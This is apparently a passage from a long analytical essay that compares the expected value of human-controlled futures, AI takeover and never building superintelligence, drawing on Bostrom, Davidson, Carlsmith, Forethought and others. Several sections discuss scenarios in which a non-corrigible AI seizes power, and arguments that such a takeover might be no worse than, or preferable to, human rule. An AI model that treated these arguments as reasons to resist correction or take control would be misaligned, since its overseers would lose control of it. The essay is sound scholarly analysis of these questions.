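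They also try to persuade people who care only about reducing suffering. Using numbers they call wild guesses, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on cruel ones, so about 2.5% of the total goes to creating new suffering. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings who matter morally, in which case a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving suffering that already exists. The expected share spent on relieving suffering is then 0.2 × 0.25, or about 5%, so by this estimate humanity's survival would remove twice as much suffering as it created.

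DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, not 40 to 1. DiGiovanni's reason is that the agents who spread furthest will tend to be those who like spreading life, and they may see creating more miserable beings as a way of helping those beings. At 10 to 1, new suffering takes 10% of the resources and relief about 4.5%, which reverses the conclusion. The break-even ratio is roughly 20 to 1, and I know of no evidence we could use to determine whether the future ratio will be above or below that.

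Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that human extinction may not leave the universe empty, because another species or aliens might settle the same region and treat others worse. DiGiovanni points out that if human settlement would be bad and there is a 25% chance that anyone else would settle the region, their settlement would have to be more than four times as bad as humanity's for extinction to be the worse option. Latecomers would also reach fewer galaxies. He thinks, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs might cause slightly less suffering than humans would, whereas Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future based on human values would be preferable on nearly all moral views.

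Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that keeping humanity going so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space is less valuable than it sounds, because the main risk comes from descendants who wouldn't decide well. In their made-up example, if a suffering-focused view is right, settlement is worth −10 under good agents and −100 under indifferent ones. If a balanced view is right, it is worth 100 under good agents and −5 under indifferent ones. With all four cases equally likely, the average is −3.75. If good agents learned that the suffering-focused view was right, they would stay at home, changing the −10 to 0. The average would rise only to −1.25, because the indifferent agents would settle space anyway.

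Part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case, which doesn't depend on distant galaxies, is that work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors with worse institutions. They roughly estimate that preventing these disasters has half as much long-term effect as preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that this counts in favour of such work, but thinks people who mainly want more cooperation should promote it directly.

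The disagreement makes it less certain than the two-class scoring assumes whether the average future is better or worse than an empty universe. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if we have no idea which it is, reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than some global health charities. This doesn't imply that anyone should try to cause extinction. DiGiovanni argues strongly against trying, because it would betray other people's values, discredit the effort to reduce suffering, and risk catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world.

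### Aiming only to avoid the worst

People who disagree about how good the future will be can still agree on which futures to avoid. *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (Gloor, 2016) proposes "fail-safe" measures for AI. Developers would identify the outcomes they least want and take steps to avoid them, so that even if they lost control of the AI, the result would not be one of those outcomes. Gloor thinks this may be much easier than getting everything right, because it only requires avoiding certain outcomes rather than achieving one of a small set of good ones.

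In the example above, preventing the near miss entirely would move 0.1 percentage points of probability from −100 to 0, a gain of 0.1. That is twice the gain from moving 5 percentage points to the best outcome. A measure that stopped nine near misses out of ten would reduce the loss from 0.1 to 0.01, and the alignment work would then have a net value of +0.04 instead of a negative one.

Gloor says that avoiding vast suffering is important on many moral views. People who hold those views may still differ on how much to give up for it. If the near miss is worth only −1, preventing it gains 0.001, one fiftieth of what the alignment work gains. Someone who values the near miss at −1 would welcome a fail-safe that required no sacrifice but refuse one that significantly delayed alignment.

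Building a fail-safe could also be awkward. The most direct one would teach the AI to recognise extreme suffering and avoid it above all else, but that gives the AI the information Yudkowsky wants to keep out of it, and Tomasik is unsure whether explicitly giving an AI a concern for suffering would help. Yudkowsky's single label for death and everything worse avoids this danger, but it produces an AI with no preference between everyone dying and everyone suffering forever, which is the difference that matters most to Gloor.

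## Valuing futures that stay under human control

The near-miss calculations gave an aligned future a value of 1, which assumes that people who kept control would certainly make the best use of the reachable universe. Suppose instead that they would achieve only a tenth of the best feasible value on average, so that G is 0.1, and that a takeover leads to a future worth 0.05. If G were 1, a takeover would lose 95% of the value, and cutting its chance by one percentage point would gain 0.0095. With G at 0.1, a takeover loses half the value, and the same cut gains 0.0005, a nineteenth as much. An error in G can therefore distort a decision as badly as an error in M.

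Successful alignment doesn't guarantee a high G. An AI that does what people want will produce a great future only if they want one.

### How a rich and free society could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe mistakes that their common-sense utopia in the solar system could make without noticing, because everyone would still get most of what they wanted for themselves. One is staying small, since the people already there gain nothing from extra galaxies full of other people. For many of the other mistakes, the opposite choice would be just as serious a mistake on some moral view.

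| Decision | One way to lose most of the value | The opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Status of digital minds | Owners treat them as software, and vast numbers of them live far worse than they could | They get full voting rights, multiply faster than humans and soon run society, although human values were what mattered |
| Kind of life | "Happiness machines" feel constant bliss without friendship or knowledge, although those mattered too | People lead rich, varied lives, although the same resources could have produced far more bliss |
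| Number of lives | A few people live extremely well, although total welfare was what mattered | Huge numbers of people are slightly happy, although only welfare above some higher level counts |
| Distant galaxies | Settlers fill them, although they should have stayed wild | Governments keep them as nature reserves, although they could have held flourishing lives |

A society that hasn't worked out which view is right therefore often has no safe option. People today can mostly ignore these disputes because money, health and education make a life better according to every major theory of wellbeing, but a civilisation that can design minds from scratch will have to choose between the theories.

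Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. People with many different moral views see something comparable today. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about all countries point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These groups disagree about what the catastrophe is but agree that a fairly prosperous world can contain one. The examples show that serious moral errors are common, but how much of the future's value an error would destroy depends on the moral view.

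### Which ethical views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the futures that are likely if nobody makes a special effort to bring about what is best. They call a view "fussy" if it counts very few of these futures, say under 1%, as achieving at least half of the best feasible value, and "easygoing" if it counts many more.

Linear views are fussy because they require people to use most of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and to use them in almost exactly the right way. The second requirement comes from the suspicion that the best uses of matter are far better than typical ones. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of a galaxy is worth 1 and a typical use 0.01, a civilisation that divides its galaxies evenly among a hundred uses, including the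 best one, averages only about 0.02 per galaxy.

Views that cap goods and bads separately are fussy about suffering because a tiny amount of it can cancel half the value, as in the earlier star-system example. The main easygoing view instead caps humanity's net contribution (goods minus bads), but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible.

They illustrate the general problem with a model in which the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, which they treat as the best feasible value. The average future is therefore 6.5% as good as the best feasible one, and about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good.

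These figures depend on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average future would achieve about 17% of the value of the best, and 13% of futures would achieve at least half. A society that reflects carefully might get several moral questions right for the same reason, so the true figures could lie between the two cases.

The model leaves out futures of negative value, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0. Yet people who kept control could create suffering on a vast scale, for example by punishing wrongdoers without limit. If 5% of human-controlled futures were worth −1 and the rest averaged 0.065, G would be only 0.012. Moorhouse and MacAskill do allow for negative futures when they compare moral views, and on one view they score the worst feasible future at −10,000. This fault is therefore limited to the toy model, but it affects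 any estimate of G taken from that model.

### Whether people would agree on what is good

Even if very few possible futures are very good, people might still reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most people with power would reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it.

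One reason for hope is that many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and superintelligent advisers could settle these disputes. Forethought expects this to help but doubts it would be enough. People now agree on the value of health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal. With better technology, people could pursue their final goals directly, and these goals differ. A life designed for maximum pleasure might end up with hardly any preferences, so it would be worth little to someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences.

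Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Some agreement came from pressure rather than reflection. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

People may also ignore good advice. Politicians tend to pick advisers who already share their outlook. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers.

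Enormous wealth could make people more generous if it satisfied all their selfish wants, but some of those wants have no limit, such as the wish for more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival. Forethought notes that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the correct view might seem so alien that people would learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, nothing would lead people who start from different values to the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best, and on what kind of brain or computer produced it most efficiently.

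### Whether they could trade their way to a good result

People with different values may not need to agree if they can trade, as in Greenblatt's example of altruists who buy distant galaxies cheaply. A majority that wanted a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to a minority that wanted as much total welfare as possible. Forethought considers such a compromise the most likely route to a great future if only a narrow range of futures would count as great.

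Trade works less well between groups that both want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, because each loses a lot by giving up a galaxy. Sometimes one project can serve both groups. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create minds that have both. Two groups that worship different gods have no such compromise, and each may gain more from trading with environmentalists than with the other.

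If the right view is linear, the share of the universe its holders get depends on how many other people also want unlimited resources. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population, so if one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists make up about a tenth of people with linear wants. If half of these altruists held the right view, and everyone with linear wants had equal resources and bought out everyone else, holders of the right view would control about 5% of the universe.

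Threats to create suffering could destroy much of this value. Suppose the future would otherwise be worth 0.1 on the right view, where 1 is the best possible future, and people use 0.1% of the universe to carry out threats. If each galaxy used this way is a hundred times as bad as a galaxy put to its best use is good, the threats subtract 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and bring the total to zero. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right view.

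### Putting a number on G

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after further analysis. These figures are his own judgement and rest on arguments about societies that nobody has observed.

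They aren't quite estimates of G either. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so MacAskill's figure leaves out the worst human-controlled futures. Christiano's 2023 numbers imply that 31% of futures without a takeover are ruined. If those are worth nothing and the rest average 7.5% of the value of the best future, G is 0.69 × 0.075, or about 0.05.

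An analyst can also build up G from different kinds of future, as with M. The inputs below are examples for someone with a linear view, and the probabilities assume that no AI takes over.

| Human-controlled future | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with power agree on what is good and pursue it | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Some people do, and trade gets them a large share | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
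| People are rich and free but use space for other things | 40% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| One person or a small group rules permanently | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers from a collapse | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Humans create suffering on an astronomical scale | 1% | −1 | −0.01 |
| **G** | | | **0.091** |

Nearly all the value comes from the first two rows, which cover 30% of the futures. Doubling the chance of broad agreement to 10%, with the added probability taken from the third row, raises G to about 0.14. Scoring astronomical suffering at −10 lowers G to 0.001. Someone with an easygoing view might instead score the rich and free society at 0.8, which would raise G to at least 0.4.

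### If value is fragile, other people's values are a problem too

People who accept value fragility usually apply it to AI. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* points out that the argument, if sound, also counts against other humans, since nothing in it exempts human optimisers.

Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures included one great experience repeated forever and pleasant illusions cut off from reality. Carlsmith has friends who approve of such futures. If they still approved after reflection, their ideal universe would be about as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips. Two people who want to maximise happiness could likewise find each other's ideal universes worthless if they ended up with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that nobody can trust even their own future self, whose values might change a little after reading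 a book.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, and he treats the argument as a reason to examine its premises. Defenders of fragility can reply that humans share bodies, genes and cultures, and so would agree after reflection. He thinks this claim is convenient and still needs a defence.

Whatever the answer, an analyst should hold G and M to the same standard. If value is the product of ten parts, an AI that gets every part 70% right scores 0.03 and humans who get every part 80% right score 0.11, so the AI's future is worth about a quarter of theirs. Comparing the AI's 0.03 with a perfect 1 would greatly overstate the loss from a takeover.

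Forethought adds a reason to expect G and M to be closer than people assume. If the target is narrow, shared human preferences are probably too vague to lead everyone to it. Humans would need something outside human nature to bring them to agreement, such as unusually strong arguments for the right view, and that might persuade AIs as well. If nothing like that exists, most humans will miss the target too. This casts doubt on the common belief that humans would agree with one another on reflection but AIs wouldn't agree with them. The argument is weaker for someone with an easygoing view, because humans could disagree about details and still produce good futures.

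Carlsmith also suggests that much of the danger comes from letting any single agent control everything. People with different values live together now partly because nobody has that much power.

### What a takeover reveals about whoever achieved it

AI could give that power to one person or a small group, and the resulting dictatorship would count as part of G. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists this danger among the world's most pressing problems in *Extreme power concentration*, but it ranks AI takeover first.

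Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls the work a rough research note. He starts from the claim that AIs will on average live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than a society can a person, and they can try to reward only good behaviour.

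But the AI or person that took over would not be an average one. If an AI seizes power, its training failed to make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and leave humans in charge. Davidson argues that its goals might still be fairly good, since an AI could take over to promote human welfare.

This is less reassuring if the two failures tend to occur together. Suppose training fails to make AIs corrigible 10% of the time and fails to give them good goals 10% of the time, and every AI that isn't corrigible takes over. If the failures are independent, 90% of the AIs that take over have good goals, but if the failures always occur together, none do. Greenblatt's view that a successful takeover is strong evidence of bad values is closer to the second case. Davidson expects something in between, and he accepts that the values of future AIs are much harder to predict than those of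 humans.

The people most willing to take over the world are probably more narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average. They may also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have those two traits, since developers would try not to encourage them. But rulers often hurt people to gain or keep power, and a ruler with a secure position and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Some early readers of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

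Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might make a disastrous mistake when dealing with threats from other powers, whereas an AI able to take over would probably be clever enough to avoid one. This advantage disappears if the ruler listens to AI advisers.

### Whether heavier reinforcement learning would make AI values worse

Davidson was extrapolating from the models of early 2025, which developers had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. He raises the important objection that future AIs may get most of their later training from reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic score rewards success. This could teach them to save time and resources and to avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might fill the universe with efficient projects that have almost no value. He still expects some of the training in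 helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty to last, so such an AI would waste much of the future but also create a good deal of value.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to pretraining and a little human feedback, but not if they relied much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI did with its o1 model. Davidson asked whether that would make takeovers worse or only more likely, and the reader answered that it would do both. Another reader replied that developers could still shape an AI's values by choosing its training data. A third doubted this, because neural networks often learn goals that their trainers didn't intend, as when one learned to identify rulers instead of tumours.

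The third reader also argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, since almost no capable person wants human extinction. Someone answered that past rulers needed other people, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The reply was that things can still improve while some people are alive. That is less likely if AI makes the ruler's position permanent.

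### When replacing one takeover with another helps

Let H be the average value of the future after a human takeover. Moving a probability q from AI takeover to human takeover changes expected value by

q × (H − M)

so it helps only if H is greater than M. If H is 0.02 and M is 0.05, moving ten percentage points loses 0.003.

H is very sensitive to the chance of a cruel ruler. Suppose 99% of human takeovers lead to a future worth 0.06 and 1% lead to astronomical suffering worth −10. H is then 0.059 − 0.1, or about −0.04, so an empty universe would be better on average. The same calculation applies to M, because an AI might also create suffering.

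Preventing an AI takeover doesn't usually lead to a takeover by a human dictator. Suppose a future in which many people share power is worth 0.1, while a human takeover (H) is still worth 0.02 and an AI takeover (M) 0.05. Preventing an AI takeover then loses value on average only if more than 62.5% of the prevented takeovers become human ones.

The average M may be the wrong figure for this test. One LessWrong reader noted that alignment work makes the difference in close cases, where an AI that narrowly missed being aligned may keep some human values. If its future would be worth 0.08 instead of 0.05, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 25%.

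Someone who counts only people alive today may reach a different conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover kills half of them on average, as Greenblatt estimates, a human takeover kills a tenth, and survivors' lives are worth 0.8 either way. The AI takeover is then worth 0.4 (M) and the human takeover 0.72 (H), so she would prefer the human takeover. She would prefer the AI takeover only if survivors' lives under the human ruler were worth less than about 0.44.

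## Deciding whether and when to build superintelligence

An analyst who has put numbers on G, M and S can work out how large a chance of takeover is worth accepting. Building superintelligence beats never building it when (1 − p)G + pM is greater than S. As long as G is greater than M, this is the same as

p < (G − S)/(G − M)

The numerator is how much better an aligned future is than one without superintelligence. The denominator is how much worse a takeover is than an aligned future. The table gives the highest acceptable p when G is 1.

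| | M = −10 | M = −1 | M = 0 | M = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.1 | 8% | 45% | 90% | No limit |
| S = 0.5 | 4.5% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| S = 0.9 | 0.9% | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |

If S is 0.5, someone who scores takeover at zero will accept any risk of takeover up to 50%. If a takeover is really worth 0.2, she will refuse to build at a risk of 55%, although building would be better. If it is really worth −1, she will agree to build at a risk of 30%, although she should refuse.

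An error in S can distort the limit even more. If M is 0, raising S from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limit from 50% to 10%. S is close to 0 on the linear view but could easily be above 0.5 on a bounded one.

The top right corner has no limit because a takeover there is better than never building, so building is the better choice whatever the chance of takeover. If M is greater than G, as it could be for someone persuaded by Barnett, the inequality flips and a higher chance of takeover counts in favour of building.

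### Forty years of life or 1,400

The formula is easiest to fill in for someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because she can measure outcomes in years of life. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would find ways to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also supposes that failure kills everyone immediately. So G is 1,400, S is 40 and M is 0, and the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%.

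Bostrom thinks humanity, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, is like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades. He therefore rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

The 97% limit depends on how long people would live after success and on how much they value distant years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 20/60, or 33%. The next table shows the results of Bostrom's formulas under several other assumptions.

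| Assumption about life after success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with value rising as years to the power 0.74 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, but life is twice as good | 72% |
| The same discount, life twice as good, and the power 0.74 | 61% |

The power 0.74 is a typical health-economics estimate of how the value of extra years declines, and it has little effect here. Discounting has a much larger effect, because it makes the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33.

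Someone who thinks that years past about 70 add little to a life would accept even less risk. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and he cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### If failure doesn't mean death

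Bostrom assumes that everybody dies, so M is zero in his calculation. The next table keeps his figures of 40 and 1,400 years and changes only what happens to people after a takeover.

| After a takeover | M in years | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | 0 | 97% |
| Half die at once and half live another 40 years | 20 | 98.6% |
| Everyone lives another 40 years | 40 | No limit |
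| Everyone suffers for 1,400 years, each as bad as a good year is good | −1,400 | 49% |
| The same, but each year is ten times as bad | −14,000 | 9% |

If people would live out their lives under the AI, a takeover would be no worse for them than never building superintelligence, so no risk of takeover is too high on this measure. Bostrom likewise says the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", since it is far from certain that everyone would die.

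*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't make the opposite adjustment for fates worse than death. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought this omission was its main mistake, and gave the example of permanent servitude, which could follow even from successful alignment if powerful people aligned the AI to themselves. Another replied that nobody would have an economic reason to enslave people once machines were better at everything. The first reader answered that the powerful also want to feel dominant.

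Servitude of this kind would lower G. If a tenth of aligned futures gave people 1,400 years of misery, G would fall to 0.9 × 1,400 − 0.1 × 1,400 = 1,120. The limit would still be 96% if takeovers killed everyone, but 43% if they instead caused 1,400 years of misery. So the objection is strong only if the bad outcomes are common, or if they are much worse than a good life is good.

### What extra wealth is worth

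Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

A simpler, one-time choice shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, and consumption rises to c times that level if the AI works. One person values a year at 6 + ln(c), and another values it at 7 − 1/c. A 1% rise from today's level is worth about 0.01 to both of them, but they disagree about large gains because the first person's value has no upper limit and the second's can never exceed 7.

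| Consumption if the AI works | Highest acceptable risk, no ceiling | Highest acceptable risk, ceiling of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times today's | 54% | 14% |

The second person would never accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction, however rich the AI could make her. But if the AI also doubled her lifespan, a tenfold rise in consumption would bring the value of her life to 2 × 6.9 = 13.8, compared with 6 without the AI, and she would accept a risk of up to 57%. A person who already has plenty of money may still want a much longer life, even if she doesn't want much more money. The acceptable risk also rises greatly in Jones's model once AI can reduce deaths.

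### How long to wait

In practice, people can turn down a risky launch today and accept a safer one later. Bostrom's second model adds this option to the choice between building now and never building. In this model, each year of waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction because safety research continues, but about 2.5% of people die that year before they can benefit.

Suppose the current risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year of work then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth about 70 years of life to each person (0.05 × 1,400). But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 700 years on average. That is a loss of about 17 years, so waiting is better. If the risk is already down to 10%, another year of work gains each person only 14 years of life and loses about 31, so launching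 is better.

The gain and the loss are equal when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which risk falls, about 0.105 for an improvement of 10% a year. With these numbers, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, they would wait 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die in that time, and the rest would face a 19% chance of being killed at launch. A person alive at the start would still have a 64% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

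| Safety improvement per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

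(For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4, so the printed figure seems to be a mistake.)

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow. Fast progress lowers the risk enough within a few years, and without progress, waiting doesn't lower it. A 3% discount rate has a large effect on the best delay when progress is slow and little effect when it is fast. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years.

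The 40 years is an average, and people far from it should want very different launch dates. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would do best to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left, nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

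Medical progress without superintelligence could also justify a longer delay. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay in the same example would be 24 years instead of 9.4. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader suggested preserving people's brains by freezing or chemical fixation until someone could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on preservation or on ageing would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought it somewhat likely that current preservation methods work, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them.

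### Whether only living people should count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly only their wellbeing. The calculation leaves out future generations, whom Häggström cares about. He also expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

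Häggström's claim about what most people would say is a guess. His point about consent doesn't depend on it, because a gamble can be good for people even if nobody has the right to take it for them. Bostrom says that he is taking the person-affecting view and leaving the impartial one for future work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom present the conclusions as the result of a calculation rather than as his own recommendations.

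Bostrom answered several related objections from readers on LessWrong. Jan Kulveit noted that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a whole, but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament" in which several views bargain. He added that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had planned but left out. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed, even though Bostrom had said that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

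Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If only living people count, and only AI can give them enormously long lives, almost any gamble will look worthwhile. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they care about their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but said governments still care a good deal about extinction, since they plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead.

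Another reader doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. The survey's participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them in the most direct way.

We can calculate how much a person would have to care about the future to change Bostrom's answer. Suppose she values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, and that humanity will survive unless superintelligence destroys it. Both G and S then rise by V, and the limit becomes 1,360/(1,400 + V).

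- If V is 40, as much as her whole remaining life, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%.
- If V is 1,400, the limit is 49%.
- If V is 14,000, the limit is 9%.

Surprisingly, on this model, someone who would give her life for humanity's survival should still accept a 94% chance of human extinction, because the 40 years she has left are so few compared with 1,400. With a 3% discount rate, the same degree of concern (her whole remaining life, now worth about 18 years) lowers the highest acceptable risk from 44% to 28%. So Habryka is right that the moral view matters a great deal, but the extreme numbers also depend on valuing the thirteenth century of one's life as highly as the first.

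Concern for the future has more effect on timing, because humanity's future doesn't shrink as individuals die. If V is 1,400 and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 17, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 8%.

Bostrom also mentions that the probability in his model can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. The model therefore treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 19% of people, chosen at random, so that the others can live for 1,400 years. Killing 19% of people for this purpose would horrify most people. Yet anyone who gives humanity's future any weight should think the 19% chance that everyone dies is worse, because it might leave no survivors.

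### The cost of delay on the impartial view

As Bostrom argued in 2003, a delay matters little to an impartial evaluator compared with a permanent loss. By Ord's figures for how fast the reachable universe is shrinking, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by even a billionth.

The more serious downside of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity's prospects first. In a simple model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, Binder weighs this risk against the risk from superintelligence. In this model, the chance of a good future is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. People should therefore wait as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of surviving until launch shrinks.

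If the risk of a failed launch falls at a steady rate r and the background risk of extinction is h per year, the best time to launch is when the risk of failure reaches

h/(h + r)

In Binder's example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, people would build superintelligence once its risk fell to 0.9%. Starting from 50%, they would wait about 38 years. Bostrom's formula gave 9.4 years for the same starting risk and progress, almost entirely because his model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, while Binder's example assumes a 0.1% annual chance that humanity dies out.

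The best launch risk also depends on M, the score for a takeover. Binder assumes that failure loses everything, so M is 0. If M isn't 0, the best launch risk is the figure above divided by (1 − M/G). If a takeover is worth half as much as an aligned future, the best launch risk is 1.9% and the delay is 31 years. If a takeover is as bad as an aligned future is good, they are 0.5% and 44 years. These changes are large, but smaller than the change from counting only living people to counting everyone.

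On the impartial view, the acceptable risk is therefore much higher when the alternative is never building superintelligence than when it is building it later. For someone with a linear scale, S is close to 0, so if M is also 0, she should prefer building now at a 90% risk to never building. But if she can wait, she should wait until the risk is below 1%. The high limit is an argument against a permanent ban, but not for building sooner.

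Her answer depends heavily on the background risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell described an older model of the same trade-off, which assumes that safe AI would make other extinction risks negligible. It used median estimates from a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 gives about one point every six years. On those numbers, bringing AI forward by six years is worthwhile only if doing so adds less than about one point to the risk from AI.

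Individual governments may also accept more risk than is best for humanity. In Binder's model, a government that expects a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch superintelligence once the risk fell to about 9%, ten times the threshold for humanity as a whole. Sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, when it might otherwise have waited long enough for other countries to negotiate a safer plan.

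### What a call to slow down has to show

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom presents his paper partly as a reply to them, but his model also favours a long delay on their estimates. If the risk is 99%, he calculates that the best wait is 16 years with safety progress of 10% a year, 36 years with 1% and 58 years with 0.1%. With no progress, the best choice is never to build. Bostrom also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, although their proposed treaty has no end date. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how high the risk is and how fast it can fall.

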